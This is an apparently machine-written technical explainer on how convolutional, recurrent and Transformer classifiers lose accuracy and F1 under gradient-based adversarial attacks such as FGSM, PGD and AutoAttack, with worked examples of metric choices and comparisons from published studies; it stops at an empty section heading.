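# How convolutional, recurrent and Transformer models lose accuracy and F1 under gradient-based attacks

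## What are the three architectures, and how does a gradient-based attack work on them?

A gradient-based attack uses a neural network's own derivatives to find a small change to an input that makes the network misclassify it. A change too small for a person to notice can still greatly reduce accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a small image network that classified 99.2% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 6.4% under the simplest gradient-based attack. Researchers have since run the same few attacks on three families of network: convolutional networks, which work mostly on images; recurrent networks, which work on text and other sequences; and Transformers, which work on both.

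All three architectures turn an input x, a list of numbers, into one score per class. The softmax function converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities that sum to one. A loss function L(θ, x, y), where θ is the network's weights, then measures how badly the probabilities fit the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the output layer, and then changes the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker continues backpropagation to the input, keeps the weights fixed, and changes the input to increase the loss.

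### Convolution, recurrence and attention

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across an image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a pattern that moves across the image produces the same response in its new place (translation equivariance). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses a typical small network for digits. It has two layers of 32 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels; a pooling layer that keeps the largest value in every 2-by-2 block; two layers of 64 filters; another pooling layer; and two fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before it. A ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, follows each layer of filters. Each value depends on a 5-by-5 patch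 of pixels after the first two layers, and on a 16-by-16 patch after the second pooling layer.

A recurrent network works through a sequence one element at a time and carries a state, a vector of numbers, from each step to the next. In slightly different letters, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the update as

hₜ = W σ(hₜ₋₁) + U xₜ + b

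where xₜ is the input at step t, hₜ is the state, σ is a squashing function such as tanh, and the weights W, U and b are the same at every step.

The best-known variant, the long short-term memory network or LSTM, adds a memory cell cₜ and three gates. Each gate is a vector of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current input and its own previous output. Leaving out some optional links from the cell to the gates, the form in *LSTM* (2015) is

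cₜ = fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ ⊙ zₜ

yₜ = oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and zₜ is the candidate for new content. The input gate i sets how much new content enters the cell, the forget gate f how much of the old content stays, and the output gate o how much of the cell reaches the output. The forget gate was a later addition by Gers and colleagues, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015).

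A Transformer splits its input into tokens and mixes them by self-attention. For every token the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of them a vector. The formula in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

The dot product of token i's query with token j's key gives a score. The network divides the score by the square root of the key's length, and softmax turns each token's scores into attention weights Pᵢⱼ that sum to one. The output for token i is the weighted average of all the values. In text, the tokens are words or pieces of words. For images, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches and uses each patch as a token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels cut into 16 by 16 patches gives 196 tokens. After the first attention block, every token can depend on the whole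 image, as *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) points out. In the small convolutional network above, each output still depends on only 5 by 5 pixels after two layers.

Models with the same type of architecture can differ greatly in size and training, so comparing architectures requires matched pairs. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) compares ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 25 million weights, with DeiT-S, a Vision Transformer with about 22 million. A model's label can also be misleading. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) compares a "CNN" with an LSTM, but its list of settings gives the CNN's hidden layers as six fully connected ones. If the list is complete, that model has no sliding filters, and its scores are not evidence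 about convolution.

### Adversarial examples, norms and budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". They looked for the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x a chosen wrong label l. To find it, they minimised c|r| + loss(x + r, l) with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, while keeping every pixel in its valid range, and repeated the search for different values of c. The direction of a change matters much more than its size. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on digits to 0%, while accuracy was still 51% under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable.

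Most later work fixes the perturbation size in advance. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example for a correctly classified input x as any valid input z that lies within distance ε of x and that the model puts in a different class. ε is called the perturbation budget. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular class. In the white-box setting, the attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients. Carlini and Wagner defend this assumption as realistic because an attacker without access can train a substitute model, attack it, and use the resulting adversarial examples on the original model.

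Distance means a norm of the change δ = z − x. Three are common:

- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

An attack budget is close to meaningless unless its norm is named. If an attacker moves each of an input's 1,000 coordinates by 0.01, the change measures 0.01 in L-infinity, about 0.32 in L2 and 10 in L1. If the attacker instead moves only one coordinate, by 0.32, the change measures 0.32 in all three norms.

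The meaning of a budget ε also depends on the units of the input. Mądry and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on digits, where pixels run from 0 to 1, but only 8/255 (about 0.03) on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Raj and colleagues rescale each feature of their network traffic to a standard deviation of one, so their budget of 0.01 is a hundredth of a standard deviation and has no equivalent in grey levels. Within one scale, small differences in ε can change accuracy greatly. ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both classify about 77% of ImageNet photographs correctly when not attacked. In tests by Bai and colleagues, a strong attack with a budget of 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level, reduced the accuracy of each to roughly 20%, and a budget of 4/255 reduced it to zero.

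### Why a tiny change is enough: the linear case

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the effect to small changes adding up across many input dimensions. For example, a linear model might multiply 1,000 input values by weights of +0.05 or −0.05 and sum the products. Suppose one example scores 0.4, and any score above zero gives the correct class. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.01 lowers each value that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each value that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change reduces the score by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, so all 1,000 reduce it by 0.5, to −0.1, and the predicted class changes.

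If coin tosses choose the signs instead, the individual changes are as large as before but mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.0005 × √1,000, or about 0.016, so noise would need a fluctuation of 25 standard deviations to overturn a margin of 0.4. The attacker's shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical shift from noise grows only with its square root. With 10,000 inputs and the same weights, the attacker's shift is 5 and the typical shift from noise is 0.05.

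The fast gradient sign method, FGSM, applies this recipe to any network whose loss has a gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker runs the input x through the network, computes the loss for the correct label, and backpropagates to get the derivative of the loss with respect to each input coordinate. Using only the sign of each derivative, the attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clips any value outside the valid range. If the loss were linear around x, no other change within the same L-infinity limit could raise it more.

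FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25. For deep networks FGSM is only an approximation, but the same ε still produced an error rate of 89.4% on a deep network for all ten digits. Training that kind of network on inputs with random changes of the same size barely helped (86.2% errors under FGSM), as expected, because random signs almost never line up with the weights. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

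The linearity of real networks is less settled. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted those along the line from an image to its FGSM version. It found many, typically more than along a random direction, so the assumption of a single linear region around the input is false. However, Carlini and Wagner had followed the target class's logit along the line from 1,000 test images to their adversarial versions and found it close to straight, with a correlation above 0.9. The two findings are compatible if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes. FGSM needs the gradient to keep roughly the same direction over a distance of ε, which is a weaker condition than linearity, but even that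 can fail on strongly curved models or with large budgets.

### Attacks in many steps

Projected gradient descent, PGD, deals with curvature by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵏ, y)))

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns the result to the allowed region around the original x. For an L-infinity budget, the projection sets any coordinate above xᵢ + ε to xᵢ + ε and any coordinate below xᵢ − ε to xᵢ − ε, which is called clipping (*Finite Gaussian Neurons*, 2023). For an L2 budget, the attacker shrinks any change longer than ε to length ε. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the region. On digits, they took 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3. The steps add up to 0.4, so a coordinate that keeps moving in one direction can reach the boundary and stay there while the others continue to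 change.

Taking several gradient steps can lower accuracy more than taking one, as Mądry and colleagues showed on a CIFAR-10 network with some resistance to attack. They had trained it with adversarial examples generated during training, a method called adversarial training. Its accuracy fell from 87.3% on clean images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, all with the same perturbation budget. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture has held up less well than the method, because the clustering shows only that PGD ends at similar values from different starts, not whether a different loss function or step size would do better. Croce and Hein later improved on PGD by changing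 these.

The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change that works, rather than staying within a fixed budget. It minimises ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), with a squared L2 norm in the most common version. The function f is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of the target class t, and it stops falling once the target leads by a chosen margin κ. Using logits avoids the flat regions of the softmax. To keep pixels valid, the attacker writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1, and optimises w freely. A search over c then looks for the smallest value at which the attack still succeeds. This process is slow. In their comparison of possible loss functions, Carlini and Wagner used 20 rounds of search with 10,000 optimisation steps each. But the attack found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks with defensive distillation, a defence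 that had appeared to cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The attack naturally produces a distance, so reporting an accuracy requires a cut-off on that distance. The label "CW" is ambiguous, since Mądry and colleagues use it for PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss inside a fixed budget. Both FGSM and the original Carlini-Wagner attack remain in use, for instance in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

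AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, removes settings that an evaluator could choose badly. They identified two weaknesses in ordinary PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the gradient of its cross-entropy loss can round to zero when the model is very confident, which is one form of gradient masking. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. AutoAttack runs Auto-PGD twice, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. It also runs FAB, a white-box attack that looks for minimal changes, and Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on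 it. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than published in all but two cases, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 models. Older attacks are still the norm outside image research. For example, the 2026 tests by Raj and colleagues use FGSM and 40 steps of PGD, with each step a quarter of the budget.

### How the gradient reaches the input

None of these attacks depends on a particular architecture. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, noted that FGSM also works on recurrent networks as long as the loss is differentiable and the inputs are continuous. Words are discrete and have no natural order, so on text the gradient reaches only the vectors that represent them, and the attacker needs a further step to get from vectors to words. The architecture does determine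 the gradient's path from the loss back to each input coordinate, and therefore which coordinates most influence the result.

In a convolutional network, the gradient passes back through the filters to the input pixels. A 3-by-3 filter covers a pixel away from the edge at nine positions, so the pixel's derivative is a sum of nine terms per filter, or 288 terms for a first layer with 32 filters. Each term is a filter weight times the derivative at one output position. Later convolutional layers work the same way. A ReLU passes the gradient on where its input was positive and blocks it elsewhere, and a max-pooling layer sends it to the largest of the four values in each block. The number of layers the gradient passes through depends on the network's depth, not the image's size.

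In a recurrent network the chain does grow with the input. Papernot and colleagues unfold the loop into one copy of the network per time step, after which ordinary backpropagation works. If only the state at the last step n enters the loss, the derivative for the input at step t is

∂L/∂xₜ = ∂L/∂hₙ · Jₙ · Jₙ₋₁ ⋯ Jₜ₊₁ · U

Each J is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the state before it. Pascanu and colleagues analysed this product as an obstacle to training, and it is also an obstacle for the attacker. If every Jacobian has norm λ, the product has norm at most λ raised to the number of steps, a bound that *On Vanishing Gradients, Over-Smoothing, and Over-Squashing in GNNs* (2025) also uses. The bound is exact for a one-dimensional state, so over 50 steps a factor of 0.9 gives 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.005, and the gradient vanishes. A factor of 1.1 gives 1.1⁵⁰, about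 117, and the gradient explodes. For tanh, the gradient is certain to vanish if the norm of W is below one. It can explode only if the norm is above one, but a norm above one does not guarantee an explosion.

FGSM uses only the sign of each derivative, so it moves every input element by the full ε even when gradients vanish, unless a derivative has rounded to exactly zero. If an early element's derivative is 200 times smaller than the last one's, moving it has little effect on the loss, so most of the damage comes from the later elements. When gradients explode, a change of 0.001 at the first step can shift the final state by about 0.1, at least until the squashing function flattens out.

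The LSTM was designed to address vanishing gradients in training. Along the direct path through the memory cell, the derivative of cₜ with respect to cₜ₋₁ is the forget gate fₜ. In the original design this factor was exactly one. *Understanding LSTM* (2019) calls this the constant error carousel and credits it with bridging gaps of more than 1,000 steps. With a forget gate of 0.99, about 60% of the gradient survives 50 steps; with 0.9, about 0.5% does. The path that helps training also gives an attacker a usable gradient for early inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues listed LSTMs and ReLU networks among the models deliberately kept close to linear to make them easy to train, and expected this to make them vulnerable. The layer after the LSTM can also shorten the gradient's path. The film-review classifier of Papernot and colleagues averages the outputs of all time steps before the final layer,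 which gives even the first word a short route to the loss.

In a Transformer, the gradient reaches a token through both the values and the attention weights. The output for token i includes token j's value multiplied by the attention weight Pᵢⱼ, so a change to that value affects the output in proportion to Pᵢⱼ. Changing a token also changes its key and query, which redistributes the attention weights. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) writes the derivative as three terms, one each for the value, key and query.

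Changing an attention score can affect the output much more than changing a value by the same amount. For example, if two tokens have equal attention weights and values of 10 and −10, the output is 0. Raising the first value by 0.1 raises the output by 0.05. Raising the first token's attention score by 0.1 instead changes the weights from 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.525 and 0.475, which raises the output by about 0.5, ten times as much. The effect of changing the score grows with the difference between the two values.

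The gradient along that second route can also become very small. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) shows that this gradient contains the factor diag(P) − PPᵀ, where P is one token's vector of attention weights. For two tokens with weights 1 − p and p, the norm of this matrix is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 when the weights are equal and about 0.02 when one of them is 0.99. Spreading attention evenly over many tokens also shrinks the norm, to 1/196 for the 196 patches of an image. In both cases, the gradient can still pass through the values.

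*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proved that the derivative of self-attention has no upper limit over all possible inputs. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) adds that the known local bounds grow with sequence length and the size of the inputs. Practical Transformers normalise the vectors that enter each attention layer, which keeps the derivative finite. Its size then varies between inputs with the attention pattern, but the first token of a sequence is no more layers from the output than the last.

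## What does an attack do to accuracy, precision, recall and F1?

An attack changes some of a model's predictions, and the same changes can lower one metric by 6 points and another by 46. A comparison of architectures therefore has to use the same metric throughout.

All the usual metrics come from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how many inputs of each true class the model put into each predicted class. With two classes, one of them counts as positive, for example malicious network traffic. The matrix then has four entries: malicious items that the model flags (true positives, TP), malicious items that it misses (false negatives, FN), benign items that it flags by mistake (false positives, FP) and benign items that it lets through (true negatives, TN). From these,

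accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of malicious items that the model detects. F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. A precision of 100% and a recall of 10% average 55% but give an F1 of 18%. Of the four metrics, only accuracy includes true negatives.

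### One detector under attack

Suppose a detector sees 900 benign and 100 malicious items. It catches 90 of the malicious items, misses 10 and raises 18 false alarms. An attacker then disguises 60 of the 90 caught items so that they pass as benign. In a wider attack, 300 benign items also turn into false alarms.

| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
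| No attack | 90 | 10 | 18 | 882 | 97.2% | 83.3% | 90% | 86.5% |
| 60 malicious items hidden | 30 | 70 | 18 | 882 | 91.2% | 62.5% | 30% | 40.5% |
| 60 hidden, 300 false alarms added | 30 | 70 | 318 | 582 | 61.2% | 8.6% | 30% | 13.4% |

Hiding 60 malicious items adds 60 errors among 1,000 inputs, so accuracy falls by only 6 points, to 91.2%. This is barely above the 90% that a program would score by never raising an alarm. Recall is calculated from only the 100 malicious items, so it falls by 60 points. The 300 false alarms lower accuracy by another 30 points and sharply reduce precision, but do not change recall.

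The result therefore depends on which classes of input the attacker alters. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that malware defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign. An untargeted attack on a whole test set produces both false negatives and false positives, and a reader cannot tell from an F1 of 13.4% alone whether the detector is missing intrusions or raising false alarms.

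Precision and F1 also depend on the mix of classes in the test set. If the detector in the last row were tested on 500 benign and 500 malicious items, and its error rate within each class stayed the same, its precision would be 45.9% instead of 8.6% and its F1 36.3% instead of 13.4%, while recall would stay at 30%. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, proves that class frequencies do not affect the average of the class recalls but do affect average precision and the common versions of F1. F1 scores from test sets with different class mixes are therefore not comparable, even if the attack was identical.

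### Macro, weighted and micro F1

With more than two classes, each class takes a turn as the positive one, against all the others together. That gives one precision, one recall and one F1 per class, and papers combine them in different ways. With K classes, nₖ inputs in class k and N inputs in all,

macro F1 = (F1₁ + … + F1ₖ + … + F1_K) / K

weighted F1 = (n₁ · F1₁ + … + n_K · F1_K) / N

micro F1 = 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN)

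where Σ adds up the counts over all classes.

Micro F1 equals accuracy when every input has one label and gets one prediction. Each error is a false positive for the class the model chose and a false negative for the true class, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains. With C correct predictions and E errors, summing over classes gives ΣTP = C and ΣFP = ΣFN = E, so micro precision, micro recall and micro F1 all equal C / (C + E), which is the accuracy.

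Micro F1 no longer equals accuracy when researchers leave a class out. *Why only Micro-F1?* (2022) points out that work on relations between entities in a text usually ignores correct answers in the negative class. Leaving out benign traffic in intrusion detection would also make the two scores differ.

Adding true negatives to the sums inflates pooled accuracy when there are more than two classes. *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification* (2021) sets the total of true negatives equal to the total of true positives in its proof of the identity, which is right only for two classes. With ten classes, a wrong prediction still counts as a true negative for the eight classes it does not involve, so a model that got every input wrong would have a pooled accuracy of 80%.

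When an attack makes a model assign every input to the majority class, macro F1 can fall far below weighted F1. For example, if three classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the inputs, accuracy is 90%. The majority class has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100%, so its F1 is 94.7%, while the other classes have no correct predictions and an F1 of zero. Weighted F1 is 0.9 × 94.7%, or 85.3%, even though the model no longer recognises two of the three classes. Macro F1 is a third of 94.7%, or 31.6%.

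The detector shows the same pattern, less severely. Hiding 60 malicious items from it lowers accuracy by 6.0 points, weighted F1 by 7.5, macro F1 by 24.6 and the F1 of the malicious class by 46.0. Opitz shows that weighted F1 can rise even when a model makes an additional error, and finds no clear reason to prefer it to accuracy.

Macro F1 usually means the average of the per-class F1 scores, but some researchers average precision and recall over the classes and then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. Suppose an attack on 990 benign and 10 malicious items makes a detector flag 980 of the benign items as malicious, while it still catches every malicious one. Each class then has an F1 of 2%, so macro F1 in the usual sense is also 2%. The second method gives 50.5%, because average precision and average recall are both 50.5%.

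Papers often don't state such choices. Opitz examined 42 overview papers for shared tasks in language processing, and fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their metric. The choice of metric can decide a ranking even without an attack. In a 2017 contest to classify the sentiment of tweets, the organisers ranked 37 teams by average recall, and the system with the highest accuracy came fifth.

### Absolute drop, relative drop and success rate

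Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 inputs correctly. An attack on all 1,000 turns 400 of the correct answers into errors and 20 of the 200 errors into correct answers. Clean accuracy is 80% and robust accuracy is 42%. The absolute drop is 38 percentage points, and the relative drop, which divides this by clean accuracy, is 47.5%. The attack success rate, the share of initially correct inputs that became errors, is 50%.

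Without the 20 accidental corrections, the relative drop would also be 50%. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, rule such corrections out by attacking only inputs that the model classifies correctly. Then

robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

holds exactly. When the attack covers all inputs, the formula is an approximation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) checked this on 36 models and 19 attacks, and success rates estimated from accuracy alone came out 3.1 percentage points too low on average. That is small next to most drops, but not next to many differences between architectures.

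Some work on time series measures an attack's success as one minus the F1 under attack. This measure includes the model's existing errors, so for the detector above it is 13.5% even with no attack.

Papers also use different names for these measures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "adversarial accuracy" for the share of all inputs that are still correct after the attack, while *RDI* (2025) uses it for one minus the success rate. If a model has 80% clean accuracy and the attack has a 50% success rate, adversarial accuracy is 40% under the first definition and 50% under the second. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) uses "attack success rate" only for targeted attacks. Its "misclassification rate" is the share of predictions that change, including changes from a wrong class to the right one. That paper calls the relative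 drop "attack deterioration", while *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) calls it "performance drop rate".

### How a ranking can reverse

If model A's accuracy falls from 96% to 48% and model B's from 60% to 24%, A loses more percentage points (48 against 36) but a smaller share of its accuracy (50% against 60%). *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) argues for using the share lost, or relative drop, because it puts models with different clean accuracy on one scale. But a model that starts near chance still has little accuracy to lose, so neither drop is informative without the clean score.

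The choice of attacked inputs can also reverse a ranking of models by attack success rate. Suppose model A classifies 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and model B classifies only the 600 easiest correctly, all of which A also gets right. On those 600 images, an attack succeeds 120 times against A and 180 times against B. It also succeeds against A on 270 of the 300 harder images that only A classified correctly. The success rate over all the images each model classified correctly is 43% for A and 30% for B, so B looks more robust. Over the 600 shared images, it is 20% for A and 30% for B. A also has the higher robust accuracy over all 1,000 images, at 51% compared with 42% for B.

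Testing only on images that every model classifies correctly makes the test fairer but also easier. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) used five convolutional networks and two Vision Transformers. All seven models were correct on only 19,025 of the ImageNet validation images (38%). Ordinary noise or a change of contrast made at least one model misclassify about half of these images, and adversarial examples made from that half worked on other models much more often than those made from the rest.

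Ozbulak and colleagues then drew 1,000 of the shared images at random 10,000 times, and found that the success rate of transfer attacks differed by 12.5 percentage points between the lowest and the highest draw. Two typical draws would differ by only about two points, because a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points in a sample of 1,000 images. A two-point gap between two architectures is therefore weak evidence of a difference between them if each was tested on a different sample.

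### Do accuracy and F1 move together on balanced images?

When all classes are equally large, macro and weighted F1 are identical, and accuracy equals the average of the class recalls. F1 can still fall below accuracy if the predictions are concentrated in a few classes. For example, a model that predicts the same class for every example in a dataset with ten equally large classes has an accuracy of 10% and a macro F1 of 1.8%.

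In *Testing the limits*, Zarras et al. (2025) report accuracy and F1 for one fully connected network and four convolutional ones (LeNet, a "Simple CNN", MobileNetV2 and VGG11). They ran FGSM, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which steps repeatedly towards the nearest estimated class boundary. The images were handwritten digits, items of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, each in ten classes of equal or nearly equal size. In all 60 combinations of network, attack and image set, the drops in accuracy and F1 differ by at most 3 percentage points.

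So F1 gave almost no information beyond accuracy here. The published figures can't support a finer conclusion, because they contain errors about as large as the difference between the two metrics. LeNet's reported accuracy on clean digits is 91% and its reported misclassification rate is 6%, but the two should sum to 100%. One attack also reportedly lowers that 91% accuracy by 93 points, which is impossible.

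The FGSM results on CIFAR-10 show how much clean accuracy matters:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 18% | 15% | 3 | 17% |
| Fully connected | 39% | 15% | 24 | 62% |
| LeNet | 48% | 19% | 29 | 60% |
| VGG11 | 50% | 19% | 31 | 62% |
| Simple CNN | 61% | 18% | 43 | 70% |

All five networks end up between 15% and 19% accuracy, so the higher a network's clean accuracy, the larger its drop. MobileNetV2 drops by far the least because it had hardly learned the task, on which random guessing would give 10%. The Simple CNN drops the most but is still more accurate under attack than MobileNetV2. Zarras et al. attribute MobileNetV2's resistance to FGSM to its separable convolutions and residual connections. It lost only 8 points from 96% on digits, but it lost 65 points from 84% on clothing, the most of the five.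 VGG11, which they rank as the most resilient to FGSM, lost 4 points on digits and 60 on clothing.

The attack settings also explain why their fully connected network did better under PGD than under FGSM. FGSM had a budget of 0.2, while PGD had a budget of 0.1 and took 40 steps of 0.001. Those steps can move a pixel at most 0.04 from where it starts, a fifth of FGSM's budget. A reviewer had to ask for these settings, according to PeerJ's *Review History*. Without them, a reader might have attributed the result to the network itself.

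### What a report must state

Two drops in a score are comparable only if both reports state the attack, the norm, the budget and its units, the number and size of the steps, the classes under attack and the type of averaging. Both must also include the clean score and the rule for choosing inputs. Carlini and colleagues found that papers differ even on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified input.

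They also recommend a curve of success rate against budget, since the ranking of two models can change with the budget. One model might keep 60% accuracy at a budget of 2/255 and 10% at 4/255, while another keeps 50% and 30%. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) adds a curve of accuracy against the number of attack steps. Curves also help when papers report different measures. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes how some report the success rate at a fixed budget and others the median size of the change an attack needs. If every input starts out correctly classified, the median is the budget at which robust accuracy falls to 50%.

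Any report that uses several attacks should follow AutoAttack's rule and count an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. Suppose two attacks each lower a model's accuracy from 100% to 60%. The combined accuracy is 60% if both attacks cause errors on the same inputs and 20% if they cause errors on entirely different ones. Averaging the two accuracies would give 60% in either case.

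An attack on tabular data may produce an impossible record, such as one with two values in a field that allows only one. When Silva and colleagues calculate an attack's success rate, they give less weight to adversarial examples that are too far from the original data and add penalties for invalid fields. An example at 1.5 times their plausibility threshold counts as 0.55 of a success, so their adjusted rate can't be compared with a raw success rate.

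For the detector, a complete statement might be: "We attacked all 100 malicious items and none of the 900 benign ones, using PGD with 40 steps of 0.0025 and an L-infinity budget of 0.01 on features scaled to a standard deviation of one. F1 of the malicious class fell from 86.5% to 40.5%."

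## On images, do convolutional networks lose more accuracy than Transformers?

At budgets below about one grey level, convolutional networks usually lose more accuracy than plain Vision Transformers, but there are many exceptions. Some Transformers do worse than a ResNet, and a different attack or different pretraining data can make the ResNet do better. From about two and a half grey levels upwards, strong attacks reduce the accuracy of both families to almost zero. These findings apply to models trained without adversarial examples.

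### The budgets at which the families differ

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) made the widest of the early comparisons in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*. They attacked 20 publicly available ImageNet models with AutoAttack and measured robust accuracy on 1,000 images. The L-infinity budgets ranged from 0.001 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.25 to 2.5 grey levels. In the Transformers' names, S, B and L stand for small, base and large, and 16 is the patch width in pixels.

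| Model | Family | Clean | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | Transformer | 77.6% | 48.1% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 75.7% | 39.8% | 5.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 79.2% | 46.6% | 8.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Swin-S | Transformer with local attention | 81.8% | 7.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet50-32x4d | Convolutional | 77.6% | 13.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
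| VGG16 | Convolutional | 71.6% | 16.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ConvNeXt-S | Convolutional | 82.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d (a variant of ResNet-50) have the same clean accuracy, so their drops are comparable. At an attack budget of 0.001, the Transformer loses 29.5 points and the convolutional network loses 64.4. At 0.003 the gap between them is under six points, and at 0.005 both models' accuracy is below 1%.

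The gap is largest at a budget too small to store in an ordinary image file. These files store only whole grey levels, so if an attacker changes a pixel by a quarter of a level and saves the image, rounding restores the original value. The attack works only if the attacker can feed unrounded numbers to the model. The smallest change a file can store is one grey level, or about 0.004. At that budget, the table implies an accuracy of a few percent at most for the plain Vision Transformers and almost nothing for the convolutional networks.

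In other comparisons too, both kinds of model lost nearly all their accuracy at larger budgets. *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges, 2021) used ten steps of PGD at 4/255 on seven Transformers and three convolutional networks. Of 1,000 images that all ten models had classified correctly, no model got more than 16 right under attack. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) allowed perturbations of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.062 on ImageNet. Auto-PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack each reduced every model tested to 0% accuracy.

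Shao and colleagues tested each model as its designers had trained it, so the gaps they found between models may partly reflect differences in training. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S the same way and found almost no gap between them at a perturbation size of 0.001.

### Differences within each family

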